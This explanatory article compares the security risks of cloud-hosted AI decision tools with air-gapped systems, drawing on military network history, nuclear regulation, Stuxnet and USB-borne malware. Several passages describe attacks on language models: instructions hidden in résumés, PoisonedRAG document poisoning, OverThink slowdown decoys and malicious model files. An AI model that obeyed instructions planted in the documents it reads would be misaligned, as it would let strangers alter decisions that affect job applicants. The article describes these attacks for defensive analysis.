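# Hacking risks of cloud-hosted AI decision tools compared with offline systems

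## What changes when an AI decision tool moves onto the internet

An AI decision tool is software that uses a trained model to make, rank or inform decisions about people, money or operations. Many are now cloud-hosted: they run on a provider's shared servers, and staff reach them over a network, usually the internet. An offline system is air-gapped: it has no wired or wireless connection to outside networks, and people bring data and software to it by hand or through a one-way link. To attack either kind of system, an outsider needs a point where they can send data to it, take data from it or run code on it. Together, these points are called the attack surface. Moving a tool onto the internet enlarges its attack surface, mostly in parts that everyday users never see.

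### One request, hosted and offline

Hiring is the clearest example. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply to any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit (quoted in Inside Privacy's *Navigating California's New and Emerging AI Employment Regulations*). The listed tasks include screening résumés for particular terms or patterns, so a program counts even if it only sorts applicants for a recruiter. The rules also require employers to keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). A hiring tool therefore tends to be linked to an archive of these records, which a thief may want even with no interest in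 the hiring decisions.

Intelligence analysis is a second example. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, described planned AI tools that would draft key judgments, check drafts against the agency's standards and flag trends for human analysts. The agency already had OSIRIS, an open-source intelligence platform that the Aspen Institute (2024) gave as its leading example of AI for triage, translation and transcription. In both settings a human makes the final decision, but anyone who can alter the tool's ranking can influence what that person reads first.

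Suppose a recruiter asks a hosted tool to rank 200 applicants for a warehouse job. The recruiter's browser sends the request over the internet to a login page, which checks a credential (a password, key or token that proves who is asking). The request then goes to the API, the interface other programs use to send requests to the tool and receive answers. The application retrieves the 200 résumés from a database and assembles one long text for the model: the system prompt (standing instructions for how the model should behave in this product), followed by the recruiter's question and the résumés. A model server runs this text through the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and returns a ranking. The application may then call outside services, such as a calendar that books the interviews. An administrative layer called the control plane creates, configures and monitors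 everything running on the platform.

The employer, the vendor that wrote the tool and the company that runs the model may well be three separate firms. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, map where such parties meet and have no particular reason to trust each other. They find five boundaries:

- between the caller and the API
- between tenants, the customers who share a provider's machines and software
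- between the customer and the provider
- between the provider and its own suppliers of data and model files
- inside the prompt itself, between the developer's instructions, the user's question and documents from third parties

Current models have no mechanism that enforces the boundary between an employer's instructions and an applicant's résumé within a prompt. Both reach the model as tokens (small chunks of text) in a single sequence. If an applicant hides an instruction in a résumé, it reaches the model the same way the employer's instructions do.

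To make the same request on an offline workstation, the recruiter walks into a locked room and signs in. An application reads the résumés from the local disk, runs them through a model on the same machine and shows the ranking on the screen. The software may still include a login page and an API, but nobody outside the room can send anything to them.

| Point on the path | What an outsider can reach: hosted | What an outsider can reach: offline |
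|---|---|---|
| Browser | Yes, through malicious web pages or a stolen session | No |
| Login | Yes, anyone on the internet can try a password | No |
| API | Yes, though most requests need a credential | No |
| Application | Yes, through the API and through résumé text | Only through résumé text that staff carry in |
| Database | Indirectly, through a flaw in the application or a stolen credential | No |
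| Model server | Yes, through queries, and other tenants may share the machine | Only through text and model files that staff carry in |
| Control plane | Yes, with an administrator's credential or a flaw in the provider's software | None exists |
| Outside services | Yes, for whoever controls or breaks into the service | None exist |

The offline column still has two important openings. Isolating a system doesn't protect it from harmful contents in a file that someone carries in, such as an AI model. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts, all of which ran code as soon as a user loaded them.

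### From public cloud to air gap

Real deployments fall along a range between those two machines. The standard vocabulary for the cloud end comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, defined a public cloud as infrastructure open to the general public on the provider's premises. Customers share pooled hardware and generally do not know exactly where their data sits. A private cloud serves one organisation only. That removes the other tenants, but a third party may still own and run it, and staff still reach it over a network. (A community cloud, which several organisations with common security requirements share, falls in between.)

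The next arrangement is connected on-premises, where the organisation runs its own hardware with an internet connection. The isolated network comes after that. Its machines are connected to each other but have no route to the public internet, though a filtered gateway may join them to some other network. The air gap is the most isolated arrangement. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) requires that the two systems have no physical connection and that data is moved between them only by hand, under human control. Shirey's example is a person carrying a disk across a room.

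"On-premises" describes where the hardware stands and who runs it, not whether it is offline. An on-premises server with a public web address exposes its login page to the internet just as a cloud server does, and may have a smaller team looking after it. A private cloud can also be on-premises, since Mell and Grance's definition says it "may exist on or off premises". *LLM in the Middle*, a review by Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), treats location and sharing as separate design choices, because a company's own server often gives many users the same model. It also describes a common hybrid, in which the user's device runs the interface and a server elsewhere does the heavy processing. A firm could keep every résumé on its own disks and still send each one to a hosted model for scoring.

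Vendors also use "air gap" loosely. TechTarget lists "logical air gaps", which separate systems on one network by means such as encryption and access rules. These are not air gaps by Shirey's test, because the systems are still physically connected and anyone with the right credential can cross between them. A data diode, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction, also fails the test on a strict reading, because the transfer is automatic. It still keeps most of the protection, because an attacker who gets something in through the diode cannot use the diode to get anything back out. The strict definition is the older one, and military networks and nuclear plants relied on air gaps of that kind long before anyone hosted a language model.

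### Three kinds of harm, and who causes them

Security engineers sort harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a decision tool that means data read, decisions altered and service stopped.

Data theft often has little to do with the model. Moia and colleagues describe a fault in ChatGPT's open-source software dependencies that leaked users' names, e-mail addresses and payment details. A hosted decision tool also relies on a great deal of ordinary software around its model, which can have similar flaws.

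Altered decisions are harder to notice because a manipulated ranking looks like any other ranking. In an attack called PoisonedRAG, which Zhou and colleagues summarise, researchers targeted tools that look up documents before answering. They planted five malicious texts per target question in a collection of millions and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. The attacker needs a way to get documents into the collection, but no password. An air gap blocks the online routes into the collection, but it won't help if staff import the malicious documents themselves.

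Attackers can stop an online service by flooding it with traffic, but they can also slow AI tools in subtler ways. OverThink, another attack in the same survey, hides decoy puzzles in retrieved documents so that a reasoning model does extra computation but gives the same final answer. Slowdowns reached 46 times on one set of questions, and where the provider charges by the token, the attack also raises the bill. There is little research on this kind of harm. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, 44.2% concerned whether the model behaves as instructed, while availability and cost, accountability, and whether customers get the model they pay for together made up 13.3%. The literature is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers stop or slow these services in practice.

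Shirey described attackers on the internet as ranging from "amateur pranksters to organized criminals, international terrorists, and hostile governments". Criminals mostly want something to sell or hold to ransom. A state may prefer to read data unnoticed for months, or to subtly influence an analyst's tool. Security researchers also break into systems, but they do it to report flaws, sometimes for a reward. Their findings prove that a system was vulnerable, which is weaker than proof that a criminal exploited it. Shared hosting adds a risk from other tenants, who are paying customers already inside the provider's perimeter, so a flaw in the shared software can expose many organisations at once. Insiders who misuse their legitimate access are a risk in every arrangement, and an air gap does little to stop them.

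### Measuring the attack surface

*An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) offers a way to quantify this comparison, and an earlier technical report, *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007), applies the approach to real software. Both count three kinds of resource. Methods are the pieces of code that receive data from outside or send data out. Channels are the connections, such as network sockets, through which an attacker can communicate with the system. Data items are stored data, such as files, that both the system and an outsider can access.

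A bare count would mislead, because some resources are far more useful to an attacker than others. Each one therefore gets a weight, its damage potential *d* divided by the effort *e* that an attacker needs to use it:

attack surface = ⟨ Σ *d*/*e* over methods, Σ *d*/*e* over channels, Σ *d*/*e* over data items ⟩

The damage an attacker can do through a method depends on the privileges with which its code runs. For a channel, the damage depends on the protocol, and for a data item, it depends on the type, since a file can hold executable code but a registry entry cannot. The effort an attack takes depends on the access rights the attacker must first acquire. The result is a separate number for methods, channels and data items, and these three numbers should not be added together.

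The 2007 report compares two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. Courier has two channels open to anyone on the network, which count as 1 each, and one local channel that needs a login, which counts as 1/4, for a total of 2.25. Cyrus has one more open channel and scores 3.25. Courier scores higher on methods, at 522.00 against 383.60. (The counts and weights printed for Courier's methods add up to 473.67, which is still higher than Cyrus's score.) Courier also scores slightly higher on data items, at 72.13 against 66.50. Which server is safer depends on which kind of attack the buyer worries about.

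The same arithmetic works for the hiring tool, here with figures invented for illustration. Damage is 5 for code with administrator rights, 3 for code with ordinary user rights, and 1 for every channel and data item. Effort is 1 if anyone on the internet has access, 3 if access requires a user login, 5 if it requires an administrator login, and 10 if it requires getting into the locked room.

| Resource | Damage | Effort, hosted | Effort, offline | Score, hosted | Score, offline |
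|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 methods open before login | 5 | 1 | 10 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 methods for recruiters | 3 | 3 | 10 | 6.00 | 1.80 |
| 3 methods for administrators | 5 | 5 | 10 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| **All methods** | | | | **19.00** | **4.30** |
| Public web connection | 1 | 1 | absent | 1.00 | 0 |
| Link to a calendar service | 1 | 3 | absent | 0.33 | 0 |
| Control-plane connection | 1 | 5 | absent | 0.20 | 0 |
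| Keyboard and USB port | 1 | absent | 10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| **All channels** | | | | **1.53** | **0.20** |
| Résumés written by applicants | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Candidate database | 1 | 3 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| System prompt file | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **All data items** | | | | **1.53** | **1.20** |

Taking the tool offline cuts the scores for methods and channels by more than three quarters. The score for data items falls by only about a fifth, because strangers write the résumés whether the tool is online or offline. Different weights would change all of these figures.

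The weights are a matter of judgement, and changing them can change which system scores higher. When Manadhata and colleagues varied the weights for two file-transfer servers, one server scored higher than the other for methods under some settings (444.6 against 349.7) and lower under others (1672.1 against 1785.3). They intended the metric for comparing similar systems, so it is better suited to comparing two versions of one tool than a hiring tool with an intelligence platform.

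The score also does not include the likelihood of an attack, so a hiring archive and an intelligence database with identical software would score the same, even though they attract very different attackers. Nor does it account for how well the defender patches and monitors the system. An air gap can make patching worse because staff have to carry in every update by hand, and a neglected offline machine may have many known vulnerabilities that an attacker could use once inside. The effort figure reflects the level of access required, so a login with a guessable password counts the same as one with a strong password. The metric also does not cover side channels, in which an attacker learns secrets from signals such as timing.

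### Four questions for any breach

A score for the whole surface can't explain why a particular break-in succeeded. For single flaws the industry uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, whose current version, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* sets out, rates where the attacker must be (anywhere on the network, on an adjacent one, logged in locally or physically present). It also rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the flawed system and in others beyond it. Those ratings suggest three of the four questions that make breaches of very different tools comparable:

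1. Who could reach the system?
2. What flaw let them in?
3. What could they read, change or stop?
4. Would an offline version have stopped them?

A fair comparison sets a cloud-hosted tool against an offline version that still does the same job. Unplugging a hiring tool's server would stop remote attackers, but it would also stop applications from arriving. A working offline version would probably need a public form that collects résumés and a separate, isolated machine that stores and ranks them. An attacker could still break into the form, but would find only the latest batch of applications there instead of four years of them.

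## Why military networks and nuclear plants were kept apart from other networks

Until the 1960s, the US military protected classified data on computers much as it protected classified paper, by controlling who could enter the room. Most machines ran one job at a time, so staff could erase the memory after a sensitive job and lock the tapes away. Time-sharing then let many people use one computer at once, often from terminals in other buildings, with all their data in the same machine. Some users lacked the clearance (official permission to see secrets up to a given level) for the most sensitive files, and only software kept them from reading those files.

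In 1967 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) set up a task force on computer security, chaired by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. The Defense Science Board published the task force's findings in 1970 as *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, usually called the Ware report. The task force concluded that the technology of the day could secure a closed environment, with cleared users at guarded terminals on protected lines, but not an open one, with uncleared users and unprotected terminals and lines. It advised against putting classified data in an open system unless the owner could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure.

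Ware wrote that operating systems were already too large for anyone to test against every possible set of conditions, so designers could leave loopholes without knowing it. Programmers also built "trap doors", hidden entry points that let them make changes easily, and might forget to close them. An attacker with an illegal terminal on the line could intercept a user's sign-off and carry on in that user's name. Physical isolation had traditionally guarded against these risks, but it no longer worked once the terminals were spread across the country.

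In its covering memo, the task force asked for an end to the ban on the Pentagon using shared computers for classified work, because nobody could learn to secure such systems without running some. Its distinction between closed and open environments lasted. The hosted hiring tool described earlier counts as open because it has a public login page, though encryption now protects the line far better than in 1970.

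### The MILNET split

ARPA's research network, the ARPANET, was an open environment with military users. According to TIME's *Computers*, it linked 5,000 subscribers to 318 large computers, and anyone with a home terminal and the right phone number could dial in, as hundreds of "tourists" did. Some sites had also built their own links to other networks. Feinler (1980) sent ARPANET sites a notice instructing them to report any unauthorized gateway to the Defense Communications Agency and shut it down. The notice cited a recent break-in at a Canadian firm by someone who used a New York high school's computer and a gateway between two other networks.

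To fix this, the agency divided the ARPANET in two. Heiden (1983), in *DoD Network Newsletter No. 23*, announced that MILNET, a network for unclassified military traffic, would be created on 4 April 1983. The split would give military computers more protection and return the ARPANET to its original purpose as a small research network.

The Network Information Center's *DDN Newsletter No. 27* (1983) described a plan to do the work in two stages. On 4 October, the existing packet switches would separate computers into two groups that could not communicate directly, though they would still share some lines. Engineers would then give each network its own lines, by early 1984 if the telephone companies could deliver them in time. The first stage happened on schedule, at noon, according to NetForecast's *Fortieth Anniversary of an Internet Milestone and Our Founder Was There!* (2023).

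Even then the two networks were linked. The agency installed four "mail bridges", which passed e-mail in both directions without restriction and allowed file transfer and remote login between approved pairs of computers. MILNET was therefore never air-gapped in Shirey's sense.

Engineers had criticised the plan before it took effect. In messages to a mailing list (Horton and Postel, 1982), Horton, at Bell Labs, favoured the split but predicted that a mail-only rule would lead people to send files by mail, and Postel doubted that two small networks would perform better than one large one.

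In late 1988, the defense contractor Mitre found that an intruder had broken into one of its computers. The Pentagon responded by cutting the links between the ARPANET and MILNET, according to *Pentagon May Restore Computer Network Ties* (1988), and system managers noticed when their mail stopped arriving. TIME reported that the intruder had reached only unclassified material. Because the two networks had already been split, the Pentagon had a known set of links to cut, although the split had not kept the intruder out.

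### The Yellow Book's risk index

MILNET carried only unclassified traffic. For classified systems, the Pentagon needed a rule for how much trust to place in software, and the DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985), known as the Yellow Book, supplied a formula:

risk index = *R*max − *R*min

*R*max is the rating of the most sensitive data on the system, and *R*min is the rating of the least-cleared user. Data scores 0 if unclassified, 1 if unclassified but sensitive, 2 if Confidential, 3 if Secret and 5 if Top Secret. The rating jumps from 3 to 5 because the loss of Top Secret data does "exceptionally grave" damage, while the loss of Secret data does "serious" damage. Users score 0 with no clearance, 2 for Confidential, 3 for Secret, and 4 or 5 for Top Secret, depending on how thorough their background check was. Both scales go up to 7 for specially restricted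 categories of information. If the least-cleared user's rating equals or exceeds that of the data, the index is 0, or 1 if the system holds a category that some users are not authorized to see.

Each index value corresponds to a minimum class of computer, from C1 at the weak end to A1 at the strong end. Here is how the formula treats a system whose users all hold the necessary clearance and two that also admit uncleared users:

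| System | *R*max | *R*min | Risk index | Minimum class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret data, every user cleared for Secret | 3 | 3 | 0 | C2 if users differ in what they need to know |
| Secret data, some users uncleared | 3 | 0 | 3 | B3, or B2 with trusted developers and strict control of changes |
| Top Secret data, some users uncleared | 5 | 0 | 5 | None adequate |

For an index of 5 or more, the Center judged that no computer could yet provide adequate protection on its own. The owner had to add physical, personnel or administrative safeguards. A locked room and a separate network were obvious choices.

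Isolation lowers the index because of how "user" is defined. Users include people with no direct connection to the system if they receive its output or supply its input and no responsible person reliably reviews that material for classification. If someone connects a Secret system to an outside network without such a review, uncleared outsiders become users, *R*min falls to 0 and the index rises from 0 to 3, even though the computer and its data have not changed.

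On a strict reading, the same definition makes job applicants users of a hiring tool, even one in a locked room, because they write the résumés. Personal data counts as sensitive but unclassified, so *R*max is 1, *R*min is 0 and the index is 1, near the bottom of the scale. The score is low because the formula measures the risk that people will see data they shouldn't and has no term for the risk that a stranger will alter a ranking.

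### Nuclear plants and one-way links

At a nuclear plant, altered data is a greater worry than leaked data, because a false command to a pump could do much more harm than a leaked temperature reading.

The main US rule for nuclear plants is section 73.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*. It requires operators to provide "high assurance" that digital systems serving safety, security and emergency preparedness are adequately protected against cyber attacks. The rule also covers supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. Operators must be able to detect, respond to and recover from attacks, and they must evaluate changes to protected systems before making them.

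Under section 73.54, each operator submits a cyber security plan to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for approval, and that plan sets the specific barriers. The rule does not mention air gaps or data diodes. It also doesn't explicitly require operators to divide their networks into segments, although InfraShield, a security vendor, describes US nuclear regulations as mandating this.

Most of the technical detail is in Regulatory Guide 5.71, which describes an acceptable way to meet the rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced the current version, Revision 1, in *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023). In the memo *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*, Gavrilas traces part of the revision to a letter from the NRC's reactor-safety advisers.

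The guide's first edition, from 2010, included an example with five defensive levels. Level 0 was open to the public, and Level 4 held the most important safety and security systems. Data could flow only outward from Level 4 to Level 3, and from Level 3 to Level 2, so an attacker who broke into the company's office network would still have several barriers to cross. Designers of new reactors use the same basic idea. Sandia National Laboratories' *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) groups systems into security zones by how important their functions are.

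A data diode can enforce the one-way flow. In a typical design, a light source on the plant side sends pulses down an optical fibre to a detector on the office side. The plant side has no detector and the office side has no light source, so nothing can travel back along the fibre, whatever software an attacker controls. Many network protocols require the receiver to acknowledge what it gets, so software on the plant side has to imitate those acknowledgements. Because the sender cannot confirm that a reading arrived, it may send important readings several times.

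Some one-way arrangements are less strict. Pawar, Lawrence and colleagues, writing for the security vendor Xage, recommend sending plant data out through "a diode or broker". A broker is software that passes data between two zones. It's more flexible than a diode, but a bug or a bad setting could open a path back in.

An intelligence agency would usually point the diode the other way, so that public reports can come in but secrets can't go out. Either direction is awkward for an AI decision tool, which has to take in questions and send out answers. If the diode points inward, people can read the answers only inside the protected network, and if it points outward, someone has to carry the questions in by hand.

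### Guards

Where data must move both ways, an organisation can put a guard between the two networks. The guard examines the contents of each item to decide whether to let it through. For example, it can check whether a file has a permitted format or carries the right classification label. A basic firewall decides mainly by address and type of connection.

The simplest guard is a person who reviews a machine's output by hand. The Yellow Book's "system high" category covered machines whose users were all cleared for everything on them. Staff had to treat all output from such a machine as carrying its highest classification until an authorized person had manually reviewed it. This review also keeps outsiders from counting as users in the risk index. MILNET's mail bridges did not qualify because they passed mail without inspecting it.

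Human review is slow, but automated guards have weaknesses too. They have to read files that an attacker may have written, so the attacker could exploit a flaw in the guard's software to get in. They are also better at checking a file's format than its meaning. A résumé with a hidden instruction to a language model is still a valid document with no classified words, so a guard that checks only for valid formatting and classified words would pass it.

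### What isolation takes for granted

Isolation protects a system well under certain conditions, and the military could once rely on most of them, including a small group of users with clearances and a guarded machine room. Ware's task force wanted that room protected around the clock at the level its most sensitive data required, because secrets could remain in a computer that nobody was using. Terminals needed the same care. The task force spent little time on tapes, disks and punched cards because the Pentagon already had rules for storing and tracking them.

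The other condition was that software changed rarely enough for people to check each change. The Yellow Book accepted a weaker class of computer at some index values if the developers had security clearances and strict controls kept malicious code out before and during use. Ware's team also worried about maintenance staff, who could rewire a machine to bypass its protections while appearing to work normally.

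A busy hiring tool does not meet several of these conditions. Dozens of recruiters may use it, strangers may submit new files every day, and its vendor may want to update the software often. An employer could still run it offline, but someone would have to inspect a steady stream of files and updates, as agencies that run current AI models on isolated networks must do.

### Hidden connections and neglect

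One of the two main complaints from practitioners who distrust air gaps is that networks that look isolated on paper often have unrecorded connections. The Pentagon's history supports this. The 1980 notice to ARPANET sites was an attempt to find unauthorized gateways, and the problem persisted for many years after the MILNET split. Nextgov's *DOD pushing forward on Internet disconnect* (2000) reports that the military was still trying to close "back door" links between its unclassified network and the internet. Lieutenant General John Campbell, who led the Pentagon's network defense task force, called links between the two its greatest security challenge. A likely cause, as Horton's prediction about files sent by mail suggests, is that people who need to exchange data will look for a way around a barrier that stops them.

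The other complaint is that isolation breeds neglect. If everyone believes that attackers can't reach a machine, fixing its flaws seems less urgent. (Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, showed that an attack could also cross a genuine gap.)

Defenders of isolation reply that operators should find and close hidden links rather than connect everything else. Campbell's answer in 2000 was more separation. The Pentagon wanted to be able to disconnect its entire global network from the internet if a threat required it. In response to the concern about neglect, defenders can point out that some old equipment is hard to secure from the inside. InfraShield, which has a commercial interest in the matter, treats the boundary as the primary defense against outside threats and recommends easily replaceable hardware there.

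The critics make the stronger case about how isolated these networks were, but none of this evidence suggests that the same machines would have been safer with open connections. The stronger lesson is that an organisation has to keep looking for unintended connections, and needs working defenses inside the network in case it misses one. Section 73.54 already takes this approach by requiring operators to detect attacks and recover from them.

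The regular checks may soon become less frequent. Section 73.54 ties reviews of a plant's cyber security program to the schedule for its physical security reviews, which take place at least every 24 months. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing that fixed interval with risk-based reviews, as part of a wider effort to reduce regulatory burden. Unless the final text treats cyber security separately, the change would apply to cyber security reviews too. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a separate rule on reactor licensing as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the same executive order.

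## Natanz and other attacks that crossed an air gap

Stuxnet, the best-documented attack on an isolated plant, was malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, or at least tried to, between about 2007 and 2010. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate out the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Natanz ran thousands of them, and small Siemens industrial computers called controllers operated their valves and motors. Most of what outsiders know comes from two analyses of the code. The security company Symantec published a dossier, last revised in February 2011, and *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) compared the code with Iranian television footage of the plant. Langner treats Stuxnet as an American operation and notes that senior US officials described it to David Sanger, a New York Times reporter.

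### How the code got in

A controller has no screen or keyboard, so an engineer writes its program on a Windows PC, often a laptop, using Siemens's Step 7 software, then connects the PC to the controller to load the program. Symantec's analysts thought most of these PCs had no internet connection and many were not even on the plant's internal network. But someone still had to bring the PC, or files for it, to the controller.

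The earliest known version relied entirely on this habit. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, dates it to November 2007 at the latest and reports that it spread only through infected Step 7 project files. Opening one of these files infected the engineer's PC, which could then infect a controller. Langner infers that the attackers could get such a file onto the right person's machine, perhaps on a USB stick.

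The next version could spread by itself, over local networks and on USB drives, which may mean that the attackers had lost that access by 2009. It exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, and it carried signatures made with certificates stolen from two companies, so that Windows would accept it as legitimate software. Symantec concluded that it probably spread through an organisation's network first, then used a USB drive to reach a PC that was never connected to an untrusted network.

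Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had infected on the way. From these records, Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. One of the ten happened 12 hours after the attackers compiled the code. At another organisation, someone put the same infected USB stick into three computers.

Langner argues that contractors carried Stuxnet into the plant, because their security was weaker than the plant's and they had good reasons to plug laptops into its most critical machines. Symantec describes a similar scenario but labels it speculation, and adds that an insider could have done it. The infection records fit the contractor theory fairly well, since the attackers started at several organisations instead of one, but they don't show who brought the code into Natanz. Whether it was a contractor or an insider,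 a person carried the code in by hand, and Shirey's strict definition of an air gap allows data to be moved that way.

### What the code changed, and what operators saw

Iran's IR-1 centrifuges were an obsolete design that broke often. The plant grouped them into cascades of 164 and kept each cascade running with a protection system, which shut valves around failing centrifuges and relieved excess gas pressure. The early version of Stuxnet attacked this system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them to the control room in a loop. Meanwhile, it closed valves to stop gas from leaving the centrifuges while more flowed in. Langner thinks it also falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the exhaust valves never opened. The rising pressure strained the rotors.

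The later version attacked the motors instead. About once a month it changed the rotors' speed, normally 63,000 revolutions per minute. In one run it drove them up to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. In the next it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again, which took fifty minutes. As their speed changed, the rotors passed through speeds at which they vibrate and can break.

In this second attack, the later version suspended the controller's normal program, so any display of rotor speed would have frozen at its last value. Rotor speed hardly ever changes in normal operation, so a frozen number would have looked right. Many accounts say the control room saw recorded readings during this attack, as in the first, but Langner calls that a misconception. The screens could not reveal the attack because their numbers came from the controllers that the attackers had altered. An engineer who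 inspected a controller's program would have found nothing either, since Stuxnet hid its changes. Staff in the centrifuge hall might have heard the motors slow down if they had taken off their ear protection.

The air gap limited the attackers' control. They could not rely on a live connection to the target machines, so they had to build every instruction into the code in advance. Infected computers passed updates to each other inside the local network. Langner points out that the attackers also could not call off the attack, because the malware had no function for removing the malicious code from a controller.

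The attackers also lost control of where Stuxnet spread. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Langner attributes the spread to contractors who took infected laptops to other clients, whose remote connections then carried the worm abroad. A Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, reported the worm in June 2010. The attackers had apparently added self-spreading code because they could no longer reach the plant directly, and that code made Stuxnet much easier to discover.

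### How much damage it did

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) report in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They had expected fewer replacements, even for the fragile IR-1, and thought Stuxnet could have been the cause. The timing fits, since Symantec's earliest sample of the self-spreading version dates from June 2009.

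Langner is more cautious, since nobody outside knows how many controllers the malware infected, and the problems that international inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had another cause. He still estimates that Stuxnet set Iran back two years. In his account, the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out and baffle the engineers, since sudden mass destruction would have revealed the attack. It would also have gained them little, because in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock.

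The evidence about the target is much stronger than the evidence about the damage. The attack code matches details of the plant down to the numbering of some pressure sensors. The evidence linking the attack to the 1,000 centrifuges is circumstantial, and the two-year delay is one analyst's estimate.

### Seventeen frameworks and one kind of drive

Stuxnet travelled in a common way, though its aim was unusual. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 malware frameworks then known to target air-gapped networks. A framework here is a malicious program, or several working together, with a hidden way to pass data between an isolated system and the attacker without a network connection. ESET's researchers drew on fifteen years of public reports by more than ten organisations and re-examined some of the code. They had no samples of three of the frameworks, which they knew only from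 the leaked Vault 7 documents.

All 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and all attacked Windows. All were built for some form of espionage, and at least one also involved sabotage. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut files or "autorun" files, which can start a program when someone plugs in a drive. About half could only send stolen data out, so the attacker could not send new commands to the infected machine.

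In most of the frameworks, which ESET calls "connected", the attacker first infects an ordinary internet-connected PC, often by e-mail, and waits for someone to move a USB drive between it and the isolated network. The rarer "offline" type uses no internet-connected machine, and someone on site seems to have prepared the drive and collected the results. One of the 17 frameworks, the worm Agent.btz, infected a classified US military network (*Mind The Gap*, 2024).

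Alexis Dorais-Joncas, who led the study, says in Dark Reading's *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems* that USB drives are the only entry route anyone has observed. Many of the frameworks also exploited flaws for which a patch already existed. This supports the complaint that isolation leads to neglect, since up-to-date software would have blocked some of these attacks or forced the attacker to find a new flaw.

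The sample has a large blind spot, which ESET acknowledges. Security companies discover much new malware through reports that their products send back from customers' machines, and air-gapped machines send none. ESET's definition also excludes malware that operates inside an isolated network and never communicates with its owner. The "only USB drives" finding therefore covers only the attacks that people caught, though it is still a good guide to what to defend against first.

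### GoldenJackal's slow conversation

In 2024, ESET described two newer sets of tools belonging to GoldenJackal, an espionage group that targets governments and diplomats. The group used the first against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019, and the second against a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET could not attribute the group to any state.

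The embassy attack shows how an outsider can hold a conversation with a machine that has no connection:

1. Someone plugs a USB drive into an infected PC that is online. The malware copies itself onto the drive, probably disguised as a folder that the user already keeps there.
2. The user takes the drive to the isolated PC and clicks on the folder. The malware installs itself, examines the PC and saves a description of it to the drive.
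3. The drive goes back to the online PC, which sends the description to the attackers' server. The server replies with programs to run on the isolated machine.
4. On the next visit the isolated PC runs those programs, this time without a click.

The malware marks each drive so that it processes only those that have been plugged into both an online PC and an isolated one. Every exchange with the attackers requires an employee to unknowingly carry the drive from one to the other and back. If staff move the drive once a week, the attackers get about one answer a week.

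ESET had to reconstruct parts of this. It never found out how the group infected the first online PC, and it did not recover the component that copied stolen files from the isolated PC to the drive. It did find a tool on the online side that took files from USB drives and uploaded them.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Attackers still use USB drives to cross air gaps. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. One tool hides the files on a victim's USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, so that opening one on another computer infects that computer. A second tool uses the drive to carry commands in and stolen data out, storing both in a hidden folder that imitates the Windows recycle bin.

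Park names no isolated network that the group breached. The only clue to who the victims were is a decoy document, a North Korean newspaper article translated into Arabic, which suggests a reader interested in North Korean views. The campaign is good evidence that a state-backed group still builds tools for breaching isolated networks, but weaker evidence that the tools worked.

A case in Japan involved an isolated network. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026), citing the Nikkei newspaper and internal army documents, reports that infected USB drives came into use during earthquake relief in March 2024. The army did not notice until February 2025, when a soldier near Osaka complained of a slow computer. Investigators found the malware on six of eight drives. More than 50 computers had connected to the infected drives, and nearly half of those handled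 classified data, such as unit movements.

Early reports said someone had supplied the drives to the army. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (三村, 2026) reports that the army corrected this in September. Its own personnel had brought the drives in outside the normal purchasing system, and nobody had scanned them before use, although the rules required it. The army could not trace where they came from. The malware had earlier links to a Chinese hacking group, but because the drives' origin is unknown, it's hard to tell whether anyone targeted the army. The drives could have been cheap counterfeits that were already infected when someone bought them.

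### Leaking data by sound, radio and light

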